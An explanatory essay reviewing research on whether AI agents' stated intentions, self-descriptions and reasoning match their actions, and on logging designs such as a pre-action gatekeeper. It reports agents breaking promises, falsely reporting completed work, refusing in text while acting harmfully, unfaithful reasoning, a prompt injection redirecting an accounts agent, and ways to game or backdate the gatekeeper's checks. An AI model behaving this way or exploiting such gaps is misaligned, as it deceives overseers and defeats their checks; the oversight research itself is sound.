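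An overseer can give an agent a reason to make declarations that match its actions by keeping the declarations, comparing them with independent records afterwards, and responding to mismatches with tighter permissions or a lower reward in training. The overseer still needs the independent records to do this.

### A commitment that every model makes

ISA 580's first test of a stated intention is the company's history of doing what it said it would. Researchers have started to compile such histories for agents. In the simplest one to interpret, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (November 2026), Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) the role of an office assistant in 12 regulated domains, then tried to talk them out of following the rules.

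Each run had three turns. The researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then described a situation and listed possible actions, only some of which complied with the rules. Finally, they challenged whatever the model had chosen. Some scenarios added an urgent deadline, a manager's insistence or an argument that the rule was illegitimate, and others added no special pressure. A separate model scored the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied.

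In all 5,760 runs, the opening commitment scored 4 or 5. In the main condition, with 480 runs per model, Gemma still finished with a choice that broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%.

If every run begins with a strong commitment, the commitment appears equally often in good runs and bad ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and reading the commitment doesn't change the overseer's estimate. This would be true even if the models departed from their commitments in 60% of runs. Kang and colleagues point out that their say-do gap is in effect just the rate at which the models broke the rules, because the "say" half never changes.

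There is faint evidence that models with higher average commitment scores have fewer departures. GLM had the lowest score (4.90) and the most departures, Gemma had the highest score (4.98) and the fewest, and DeepSeek was between them on both. But three models would line up in that order by chance one time in six, and a difference of 0.08 points is too small to base approvals on. It would be better to ask a question that agents answer differently, such as which rule applies to a particular case and what the agent will do about it. The researchers suggest that a more specific question might separate the models better, but they didn't test one.

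The format limits how well the figures generalize, because the models picked from lists of options rather than carrying out work, and the opening question was about pressure in general. The departures were also not necessarily lies, since a model can answer honestly about what it would do and then give way when someone argues with it.

### Replacing the model

The experiment mainly tested what happens when a company replaces the model behind an agent and keeps everything else. Companies do this routinely, and they usually load the same instructions and stored memories into the new model. Here the stored material included a persona that called rules non-negotiable and three memories of resisting pressure. In one memory, the agent declined a manager's request to skip a verification step.

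Each model read that it had done these things, though none had. The material seemed to help Gemma, which followed the rules in 97.1% of runs with it and 91.2% without it. The difference was 1.2 percentage points for DeepSeek and −0.2 for GLM, both within what chance could produce.

Behaviour changed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, more than when the researchers ran the same model twice. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was only 0.7 points, about what a rerun could produce. The two larger shifts are still small, and the 2.5-point shift only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Swapping models does not always change an agent's behaviour, but the commitment did not indicate when it would. The researchers also tried telling the agent that its infrastructure had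 changed and its values had not, which made no clear difference to any of the three models.

A clean record therefore doesn't pass from one model to its replacement, just as it doesn't pass from one board to the next. The new model can read the old one's log, and may describe the record as its own, but it did none of that work, so the overseer has to build a new record. Telling a departure rate of 2.9% from one of 6.2% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 600 runs of each model. The same sampling problem affects any verdict on a single agent.

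### Broken promises in games

Games offer a cleaner test of promises because the researcher knows exactly what each player stands to gain by breaking one. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, groups of five agents played six well-known games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced its move, and then chose its actual move after reading the others' announcements. The announcements were not binding.

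The researchers compared the stages to separate two kinds of broken commitment. They counted a break as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement, and as impulsive if the plan matched the announcement but the agent then did something else. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five players used the same model, with the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated in brackets.

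| Game | What makes it hard | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Splitting the bill equally rewards expensive orders | 98.4 (99.8) | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98.1) |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is fun only if under half the players go | 98.6 (100.0) | 49.3 (32.3) | 36.6 (73.8) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must bear a cost or all lose | 65.7 (87.0) | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44.4) |
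| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if players catch too many fish | 10.2 (27.7) | 74.2 (54.2) | 53.8 (89.2) |
| Public Goods | Players share the pool even if they pay nothing in | 87.6 (94.6) | 25.5 (92.2) | 19.8 (91.9) |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 25.0 (75.2) | 15.3 (75.8) | 0.0 |

How often a model does what it announced varies from game to game. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another, while the share Llama broke ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. An overseer who watched an agent play Weakest Link would learn very little about how it would play the Volunteer's Dilemma. Similarly, an agent's good record on invoices may be weak evidence of how it will behave when negotiating with suppliers.

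The rate at which agents broke their announcements also changed between rounds of a game. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the rate for GPT agents rose from 10% to more than 30% by the fifth round. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish, but they now announced it truthfully.

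Frequent promise-breaking doesn't necessarily hurt the other players. In all-Llama groups, the agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so everyone did better than if they had kept their word. Like the constant compliance commitments, these announcements added no information, because both the announcements and the orders hardly varied. Someone who knew the pattern could have predicted the orders by reversing the announcements, but could have predicted them just as well without any announcements.

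However, believing announcements could lower an agent's score. Llama agents appeared to treat other models' announcements as commitments. A lone Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points a round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after reading all the others' announcements. If one model is used to approve another's declarations of intent, the approving model may therefore be too trusting, and seeing more declarations may not help it.

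Shi and colleagues warn that the private plan is also text the model wrote and may not reflect what produced the move. They also warn that their figures are not estimates for agents in real use. Still, the private plans were more useful than the announcements. In the games with the highest rates of broken promises, an observer who could read the plans would have predicted nearly all of them.

### Whether the game produced the lies

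The experiment's instructions may have encouraged deception. They told each agent to maximise its own outcome and to plan privately both what it would do and what it would say. A model trained on a lot of text about strategy games could reasonably interpret this as an invitation to say one thing and do another.

In an earlier experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned each agent a public promise and then let it choose its move in a single round. Nine models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and in most of these cases their written reasoning showed no awareness of doing so. This is weak evidence about declarations of intent, because the agents had not chosen the promises. But it suggests that premeditation was overwhelming in the later study at least partly because agents had a step for planning what they would say.

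The same group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, then tested this suspicion directly in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources, talked freely and had goals in the form of a story. The instructions never mentioned deception or strategy, but agents still deceived one another. Oddly, agents with fully aligned goals did so in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents in competition. The difference was even larger relative to the opportunities they had to deceive, because competing agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded what they had.

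With competing agents, the researchers classified about four rounds as premeditated for every impulsive one. With aligned agents, the ratio was roughly the reverse. So premeditation didn't disappear with the game format, but it was no longer the rule, and it took a different form. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the agents' goals, the agents sent no deceptive message. They had planned to withhold something and then didn't mention it.

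A say-do gap counts only departures from what an agent said it would do, so it misses actions the agent never declared. An accounts agent that did everything it declared, but also deleted a few invoices without declaring it, would have a say-do gap of zero. If an overseer punishes only broken declarations, agents may respond by declaring less.

Some broken promises are probably misunderstandings. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied agents that could apologise to each other between rounds of a game. In one trial, a Claude agent proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, a Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation. This second agent may have been describing the game exactly as it understood it. An overseer who saw only the move would count both cases as broken promises.

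### Declared plans and executed steps

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to ordinary work than games are. Three open-weight models each wrote plans for tasks on websites, in software repositories and in a simulated household. Each model then received its own plan and worked in a standard loop, choosing one action at a time. The plan stayed available, but the model didn't have to follow it. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched, in the declared order, every step of the plan that the program could score.

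Agents kept to the declared structure in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. Gemma had the lowest rate, on software repairs, and DeepSeek the highest, on a set of web tasks.

In most cases, agents kept to longer plans less often than shorter ones. On one set of web tasks, for example, Qwen kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, 8.6% of those with eight to ten, and 4.2% of longer ones. These figures are close to what we would expect if the agent had a 77% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others. By the same calculation, an agent that kept each step 98% of the time would complete a 30-step plan as declared only about 55% of the time. A long, detailed declaration gives the overseer more to check, but the agent is less likely to keep to all of it.

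A low score on this check doesn't necessarily mean misconduct. An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, whether it takes another route because a page is missing or does two independent steps in the opposite order. The check is also too lenient because it allows extra actions between the declared steps, and this matters more to an overseer. The accounts agent would pass even if it changed a supplier's bank details between matching the invoices and emailing the controller.

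Oota and colleagues also tried software that held the agent to the chosen kind of plan. Success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, and on software repairs from 36% to 44%. Part of the improvement may come from the extra structure rather than from keeping to a promise. Still, an overseer who can build the declared order into the harness, for instance by blocking the email until the agent has processed every invoice, has little reason to rely on the agent's declaration.

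An agent's words can also contradict its actions within a single turn. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or raised an ethical objection in its text while carrying out the harmful action through its tool call. An overseer who read only the text would have recorded these cases as refusals. The rate was 50.37% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.03% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are approximate because a model classified the cases.

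### Promises an agent cannot keep

Some declarations are false when an agent makes them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't run again until the user writes. They sent 293 requests to models with different sets of tools. Without any tools or information about what they could do later, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also served as the judge and so assessed its own responses.

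An overseer can find these failures with little or no record of the agent's past behaviour, by comparing the promise with the agent's list of tools. This is ISA 580's test of ability. If the accounts agent declares that it will chase a supplier next Tuesday but has no scheduler, the overseer can reject the declaration at once. Where the request was impossible, telling the open-weight models plainly what they could and couldn't do reduced their failures by nearly half.

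When a suitable tool did exist, telling the models about their environment made no difference. Every model in the study, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and never called the reminder tool. An agent may also report work it hasn't done, which is a separate problem from the reliability of its declaration. In one test in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini agent deleted no emails but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

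### A self-description is not a declaration about the next task

People who deploy agents often ask them what they are like, for example whether they are careful with money or follow instructions. The answers tend to be consistent, so they look like evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests whether they are evidence.

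Earlier researchers had given language models human personality questionnaires and found that the answers predicted behaviour badly. Perhaps human traits were the wrong ones to ask about, so Contreras wrote 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers fell into five stable groups, including one about guardedness and one about wordiness. Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' writing, had 151 people rate a subset, and compared the ratings with the models' answers.

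The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-descriptions therefore account for less than 1% of the differences in those ratings. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, although with only 25 models that figure is uncertain too. The raters weren't just guessing, because their ratings agreed reasonably well with those of a panel of AI judges (0.51).

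Guardedness is probably the trait closest to what an overseer cares about, and on it the correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the AI judges (0.53) than with the human raters (0.18), so an overseer who used one model to check another's self-description could have been wrongly reassured.

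Records of agents at work give much the same result. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of agents' runs and derived six traits from a sample of them, such as how much an agent plans. The average correlation between these traits and models' self-ratings on a human personality test was only 0.11, ignoring sign.

It is also easy to change how a model describes itself without changing much about how it behaves. When Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, instructed models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give in to a user's opinion. A company that adds "you are scrupulously honest" to its accounts agent's instructions should expect the agent to describe itself as honest, but should not assume that it behaves more honestly until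 it has checked.

An overseer may still learn more from a specific declaration than from a general one. "I am careful with payments" covers thousands of situations and gives the overseer nothing definite to check. "I will reconcile March supplier invoices and email the exceptions to the controller" concerns one run, and the overseer can check by that evening whether the agent did it. After a few hundred runs, the overseer can count how often the agent made a benign declaration before good runs and before bad ones, and replace the invented 99% and 95% with real figures.

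A specific declaration may also influence what the agent does, because its text usually stays in the model's context while it works. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) provides indirect evidence for this. It asked models for general principles and then gave them particular choices. For example, one question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the next was whether a self-driving car should swerve to do so. The models' choices often departed from the stated principle. Some of the general questions were about what people do rather than what the model would do, so part of that gap may not be an inconsistency.

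But the researchers had to start a new conversation for each question, because a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stay consistent with it. That tendency could be useful to an overseer, who wants the agent to keep to what it declared. The overseer could measure how much declarations help by requiring them in a random half of the accounts agent's runs and comparing how often the agent departs from its task in each half.

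## Recording the declaration before the agent acts

An overseer can count how often an agent keeps to its declarations only if some conduct would break them. The accounts agent declared, "I will reconcile March supplier invoices and email the exceptions to the controller." It has broken this declaration if no email arrives, but the terms are so loose that it could do the work badly and still argue that it did what it declared.

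### Wording that rules something out

A testable declaration names the task, the objects it covers, the recipients of anything the agent sends, the limits it will keep to, and the period. In that form, the accounts agent's sentence might become:

"On 3 April, between 09:00 and 17:00, I will match every supplier invoice dated 1 to 31 March against its order and delivery record. An exception is any invoice that has no order or differs from its order by more than $5. I will send the full list of exceptions in one email to the controller and nobody else, even if the list is empty. In the ledger, I will change only the match status of those invoices."

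Compare this with a vaguer version, "I will look after the March invoices and follow up as needed."

| What the agent then does | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out 30 invoices dated March that arrived in April | Fits, if "March" means arrival | Broken |
| Treats differences of up to $200 as matches | Fits | Broken |
| Copies the email to a supplier | Fits, as following up | Broken |
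| Changes a supplier's bank details | Fits, as following up | Broken |
| Sends no email | Fits, if none was needed | Broken |

The vague version fits everything in the table, so the overseer would learn nothing by comparing it with the record. The last sentence of the testable version is probably the most useful, because it covers actions the agent never mentions. An overseer can include a similar sentence in every declaration.

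Each part of the declaration also needs a record that could show whether the agent kept to it. Nian and colleagues prove that if the records lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from them whether the agent complied, however many events they contain. For example, if the ledger stores only the word "matched" and not the two amounts, the overseer can't check the $5 limit. The overseer should identify missing fields like these before the run.

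Agents keep to long plans less often than short ones, so the testable version fixes the outcome and the limits but lets the agent process the invoices in any order. The *Agent Execution Protocol*, a draft specification by Sato, shows how software could check such a declaration. The agent or its operator states each condition for success as a field, a comparison and a value, such as "unprocessed March invoices, equal to, 0", and also lists conditions under which the agent must not claim success.

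### How the Intent Declaration Primitive works

Sato also published a more detailed design for the declaration, *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which proposes that an agent submit a structured declaration before every action. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It is not an adopted standard, and the current version expires on 30 December 2026. It reports no experiments.

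The design places a gatekeeper, which the draft calls the Governing Enforcement Component, between the agent and whatever the agent can change. Before sending its email, the accounts agent might submit these entries, along with some identifiers and the time:

| Field | Accounts agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Step number | 341 |
| Object | The March invoice batch |
| Authorization | The identifier of the credential it is using |
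| Requested action | SendEmail |
| Declared goal, up to 500 characters | "Send the controller the March exceptions" |
| Kind of reason | Instruction |
| Reason in words, up to 1,000 characters | "The task set in this session asks for the list" |
| Confidence that the action is appropriate, 0 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Need for human judgement | None |

The agent chooses the kind of reason for its action from a list that includes applying a rule, drawing an inference, and retrying after a refusal. If the agent marks human judgement as "required", the gatekeeper must hold the action for a person to decide, even if the company's rules would allow the action.

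The gatekeeper then works in a fixed order:

1. It receives the declaration and the request for the action in a single call, and rejects any request without a declaration.
2. It checks the form of the declaration, including whether the identifier is new and the credential covers this object.
3. It adds the time of receipt, signs the entry and writes it to a log that the agent can't write to directly.
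4. It applies the company's permission rules.
5. It carries out or refuses the action, and logs the result.
6. If it carried out the action, it compares the action in the declaration with the action in the log.

Refused attempts stay in the log. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose email is blocked by a policy check and goes out only after the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contained only the second email, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had worked normally or found a way around the rule. In an example from the 10 June version of the IDP draft, Sato gives the log of a payment first refused under the rules and then approved by a person. It has nine entries over three steps, including the refusal and the agent's stated reason for trying again.

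Such a gatekeeper seems to add little delay. When Nian and colleagues tested software that checks and records actions before they happen, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or roughly eight seconds over a thousand actions. That doesn't include the time a model needs to write a declaration for each action.

### What the comparison catches

In the last step, the gatekeeper only compares two action names, character by character. This is narrower than the draft's description of the step, which is that it verifies whether the agent's action matches its declared intent. The gatekeeper doesn't compare the goal or the reason with anything, and no required field holds a recipient or an amount. An email to the controller and an email to a supplier are both "SendEmail", unless the company has defined a separate action for each.

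Suppose a hidden instruction has redirected the accounts agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent requests the action "ChangeBankDetails" and gives its goal as "reconcile March invoices". If the company's rules permit the action, the gatekeeper carries it out, confirms that the requested and executed action names match, and logs the declaration as verified. A person reading the entry would see at once that the action contradicts the stated goal, but the automatic check would not flag it.

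A mismatch is therefore more likely to reveal a fault or tampering than a lie. The 10 June version lists three possible causes: a software error, an agent that was coerced or compromised after its declaration, and an agent that exploited the time between declaring and acting. The gatekeeper can't tell these apart and leaves that to a human investigator.

Under the 10 June version, any mismatch triggers a critical alert and stops the session until a person decides what to do, while the 30 June version requires only a warning. Neither prevents the mismatched action, because the comparison comes after it, but stopping the session prevents the next one. The older rule seems better for an agent that can make payments.

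A more serious weakness is that when the gatekeeper refuses an action, it must tell the agent which fields of the declaration, if different, would have led to approval. The draft forbids guidance that reveals the thresholds in the company's rules, yet in its own example the gatekeeper tells the agent that it needs a confidence of "0.75 or above". An agent seeking approval can enter 0.8 next time, and its declaration then reflects what the gatekeeper accepts more than how sure the agent is.

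To limit this, the draft requires a warning when more than 40% of an agent's high-confidence declarations are refused or referred to a person, over a window of at least ten declarations. It also forbids companies from granting extra privileges based on stated confidence alone. But the warning measures how often the gatekeeper stopped the agent, so an agent that always enters 0.95 and always gets approval will never trigger it, even if half its actions are mistakes. Recording the declaration but keeping it out of the permission decision would be safer. The *Agent Execution Protocol* includes that rule in one place, but elsewhere it uses parts of the declaration in the decision.

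Auditors also need to know who wrote the words in the log. For simple agents, the 10 June version allows a reduced declaration without a goal or a reason. The gatekeeper then fills in a placeholder goal, a confidence of 0.5 and "none" for human judgement. The newer version lets the gatekeeper derive the expected outcome of a whole session from a person's written prompt. Both versions require labels on such entries, but an auditor who missed a label could think the agent had stated a goal when it hadn't.

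### What advance recording proves

If the log is sound, an entry proves that the declaration existed before the action, so nobody wrote it to fit what happened. Accounting rules require companies to document hedges in advance for the same reason.

Recording the declaration first can make a match with the records much more informative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the accounts agent departs from its task in 2% of runs, and that the records match its declaration in 95% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. A match then lowers the chance of a departure from 2% to about 0.6%. If the agent could instead choose its wording after the run from ten versions, each with an independent 30% chance of fitting a bad run, at least one would fit 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). Nearly every run, good or bad, would come with a matching statement, so a match would leave the chance of a departure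 at about 2%.

Advance recording doesn't prove that the declaration was sincere or complete, or that it gave the real reason. Sato acknowledges this in the draft's security section, describing the IDP as a declaration and not a proof and noting that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) make a similar distinction in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another individual Internet-Draft. An append-only public log can show that a record existed as claimed, but their architecture does not solve the problem of aligning the model behind the agent.

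In a system that follows the IDP draft, nobody can insert a declaration after the action without leaving signs of it, provided the signing key is safe and every action passes through the gatekeeper. The draft's claim that fabricating intent after the fact becomes "structurally impossible" is true only in this limited sense, and both conditions can fail. At the draft's entry level, the gatekeeper may be a library inside the agent's own program, and the 10 June version allows that program to manage the key. Whoever controls the program could then sign a declaration after the action and backdate it. The second level moves the key to a separate process, out of the agent's reach, and the third ties it to protected hardware.

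Even with perfect signatures, the log can't rule out an invented reason. It establishes that the declaration came before the action, but the model may have chosen the action first and then made up a reason for it before submitting anything, and the gatekeeper would still sign that reason.

Declaring one step at a time also lets the agent fit each stated goal to the results of earlier steps. If it deleted some awkward invoices at step 150, it can accurately declare at step 341 that it is sending "the list of remaining exceptions". A declaration for the whole run, fixed before step 1, doesn't allow this. The accounts agent's overseer should probably require a whole-run declaration first, and add declarations for individual steps only where an action is hard to undo.

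### A specification written by the company

In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), the people deploying the agent write an *intent specification* before the task. It records the company's intent, not the agent's, and lists the goal, how to measure success, forbidden or risky actions, ethical and domain rules, and conditions that call for extra scrutiny, such as spending above a threshold.

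Whenever the agent uses a tool, a separate layer produces a signed receipt with the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. Small programs called audit agents compare the receipts with the specification. Some apply fixed rules, some are classifiers trained on good and bad behaviour, and some check whether the agent's explanations agree with its actions. If their combined score falls too low, the system can restrict the agent or challenge it to explain itself. The system signs and stores the agent's answer.

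A hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF could rewrite a declaration but not the specification. If the specification forbids changes to bank details, the audit agents can flag any change, whatever the agent says about its purpose. However, the agent explains itself only after something looks wrong, when it can fit the explanation to what it has done. A fingerprint can confirm that a stored email is the one the agent sent, but it doesn't reveal the recipient, so the overseer has to keep the email too.

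Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, using fairly small models (7 to 13 billion parameters) that could search, run code and edit files. According to the results table, the system took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring. That is a 45% reduction, but the text reports it as 12.4%. The text also puts false alarms under 7% and the time to correct a problem at about six seconds, while the table gives 9% and 9.2 seconds. The paper doesn't report what share of violations the system missed, which an overseer would most want to know. It also introduces a benchmark, OPERA, for measuring how well such systems detect stealthy misbehaviour, but reports no results on it.

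There is little evidence that either design works, but the designs fit together well. The company's specification can set what the accounts agent may do, and the agent's declaration can state what it will do within those limits. The overseer can then compare the two before the run starts. The newer IDP draft includes a similar check for the classes of agent that need it. The gatekeeper checks the expected outcome against the agent's authorization, and a session can't begin if that outcome is out of scope.

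### Permissions as evidence of ability

When an auditor hears that a company plans to sell a warehouse, the auditor checks whether the company is able to sell it. The overseer can check an agent's declared task in the same way, by listing what the task needs and comparing that with what the agent has.

| Declared task needs | Agent holds | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read March invoices, orders and deliveries | Read access to invoices and orders only | Add access to deliveries, or reject the declaration |
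| Change the match status of March invoices | Write access to the whole ledger | Restrict it to that field |
| Email the controller | Permission to email anyone | Restrict it to one address |
| Nothing to do with bank details | Permission to edit them | Remove it |

The first row shows a missing permission. Without access to the delivery records, the agent can't do what it declared. The other rows show permissions that go beyond the task.

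Excess permissions are not evidence of bad intent. The agent usually didn't choose them, and it holds the same ones in good runs and bad runs, so their likelihood ratio is 1. An administrator may have copied them from an employee's account to save time. They can also build up when one agent starts another. Sato, in *Mandate JWT & Cross-Principal Transaction ID (XPID)*, argues that these sub-agents inherit authority that is never narrowed. But if the accounts agent asks for access to bank details halfway through a reconciliation, that request is evidence, because the agent made it and good runs should rarely contain one.

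The more excess permissions an agent has, the more its declaration has to exclude. If the agent can only read the ledger and email the controller, a short declaration covers nearly everything it could do. If it can also edit bank details, approve payments and write to suppliers, the declaration has to rule out all of these and the overseer has to check each one, which is usually more work than removing the permissions.

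The overseer needs to know what permissions the agent had when it acted, which may differ from those it has on the day of the audit. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose recording every change in permissions, including the old scope, the new scope, what triggered the change and who made it. In their example, a user's approval at 10:02 extends an agent's access from reading a calendar to writing to it. By reading these records in order, the overseer can work out the agent's permissions at any moment of the run.

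### When the plan changes

Good agents sometimes have to change their plans too. Suppose the ledger locks at 11:20, when the accounts agent has matched 212 of 340 invoices. It could add to the log, "The ledger locked at 11:20. I will email the controller the exceptions among the 212 invoices matched so far, marked as partial, and leave the other 128." An overseer should accept this change because the agent recorded it before acting, the ledger's own log can confirm the lock, and the new plan does less than the old one and includes nothing the old one excluded.

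If the agent wrote the same words after sending the email, they would be an explanation, with none of the benefits of advance recording. If it wrote, "A supplier has asked me to update its bank details, so I will do that too", the amendment would be recorded in time but still unacceptable, because it extends the task at the request of someone who has no authority over it. An amendment that widens the task needs approval from whoever approved the original.

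When an agent amends its declaration, the log should keep the original and add the amendment as a new entry that refers to it. The new entry should give the time, the event that caused the change, and the parts of the original that no longer apply. Overwriting the original would make an agent that changes its plan ten times look as reliable as one that never does.

The *Agent Execution Protocol* is stricter, because nobody can change the expected outcome once the gatekeeper has logged it. Revising the outcome requires a new session. However, the agent can declare a fallback in advance, with the conditions for using it. A person can switch the session to the fallback. If the declaration allows it, the gatekeeper can also switch automatically when the agent has no permitted route left or has been refused repeatedly, by default five times in a row. After the switch, every declaration must refer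 to the fallback. At the end, the gatekeeper records whether the result matched the original outcome, part of it, the fallback or none of these.

Fallbacks suit obstacles that an overseer can foresee, such as a locked ledger. For other obstacles, the overseer must link each new session to the one it replaces, or an agent could hide a failed plan by starting again. When an agent retries a refused action, the protocol also requires it to name something specific that has changed. The gatekeeper must reject a generic answer such as "retrying".

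An agent that amends its declaration before every departure has a say-do gap of zero, so the overseer should count amended runs separately. If the accounts agent keeps to its original declaration in 80 runs out of 100, amends it in advance in 15 and departs without notice in 5, the 5 are the most worrying. But the original declaration failed to predict what the agent would do in the other 15 as well, and anyone deciding at the start of a run whether to let it proceed has only the original declaration.

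## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Under the Intent Declaration Primitive, the accounts agent gives a reason for each action, and the gatekeeper signs whatever the agent writes. If the agent left invoice 2041 off its list of exceptions and gave the reason "duplicate of 2038", an auditor applying ISA 580's reasons test would look up both invoices. The reason is false if they don't match. But even if they do, the agent may have left 2041 out because the supplier asked it to by email, and the ledger would look the same either way.

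An overseer can go further by rerunning the agent many times without the supplier's email. If the agent then lists the invoice much more often, the email affected what it listed, whatever the declaration said. Researchers measure faithfulness similarly, though mostly with multiple-choice questions and reasoning traces rather than ledgers and declarations.

### Adding a cue

The most common test adds a cue to a question and checks whether the model acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question first without a cue and then with one, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, where C was wrong. If the model switched to C, Young counted it as influenced by the cue. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the cue.

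The professor cue appeared in 5,976 runs (12 × 498), and the models switched to the professor's answer in 2,034 of them. According to the judge, the trace acknowledged the cue in 53.9% of these, or about 1,096. In the other 938 or so, the trace argued for the answer without acknowledging the cue that had probably produced it. Some of these switches may have had other causes, since models sometimes change their answers for unrelated reasons, though Young reduced this by using the models' least random setting.

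| What the cue claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
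| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method searched each trace for certain words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods' results differ most on the professor, probably because the word search accepted any trace that reported the professor's view, while Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on it. An overseer looking for things to investigate might accept the looser standard, since a mention is enough to prompt a check, but needs the stricter one to treat a stated reason as the real one.

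The models were least likely to acknowledge being influenced by an answer presented as their own earlier one. This is a concern for agents that keep notes. If the accounts agent reads in its March file that it treated a supplier's $40 surcharge as normal, it may do the same in April and cite only the April invoice as its reason.

Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained very little of the difference.

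### Altering the reasoning

Another test keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer. If the answer after three sentences is the same as after ten, the last seven probably didn't produce it. An overseer could similarly stop the accounts agent before it compares invoices 2038 and 2041 and ask for its list of exceptions. If 2041 is already missing, the comparison didn't lead the agent to leave it out.

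However, a reason that a model writes after settling on an answer can still be true, just as a person can recognise a face at once and then correctly explain which features they recognised. Lanham and colleagues also warn that a reasoning trace can shape the answer and still be unfaithful.

The result also depends on how hard the question is for the model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that a 13-billion-parameter model scored higher on Lanham and colleagues' measure than others ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A large model may not need its trace for an easy question, and a very small one may not be able to use it.

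*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut reasoning traces at steps that appeared to be made up. This preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting at a comparable step in the same trace, which suggests that the model had often settled on its answer before writing those steps. On some harder tasks, though, models changed their answers partway through.

### From the first tests to current models

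Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes one version, which rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

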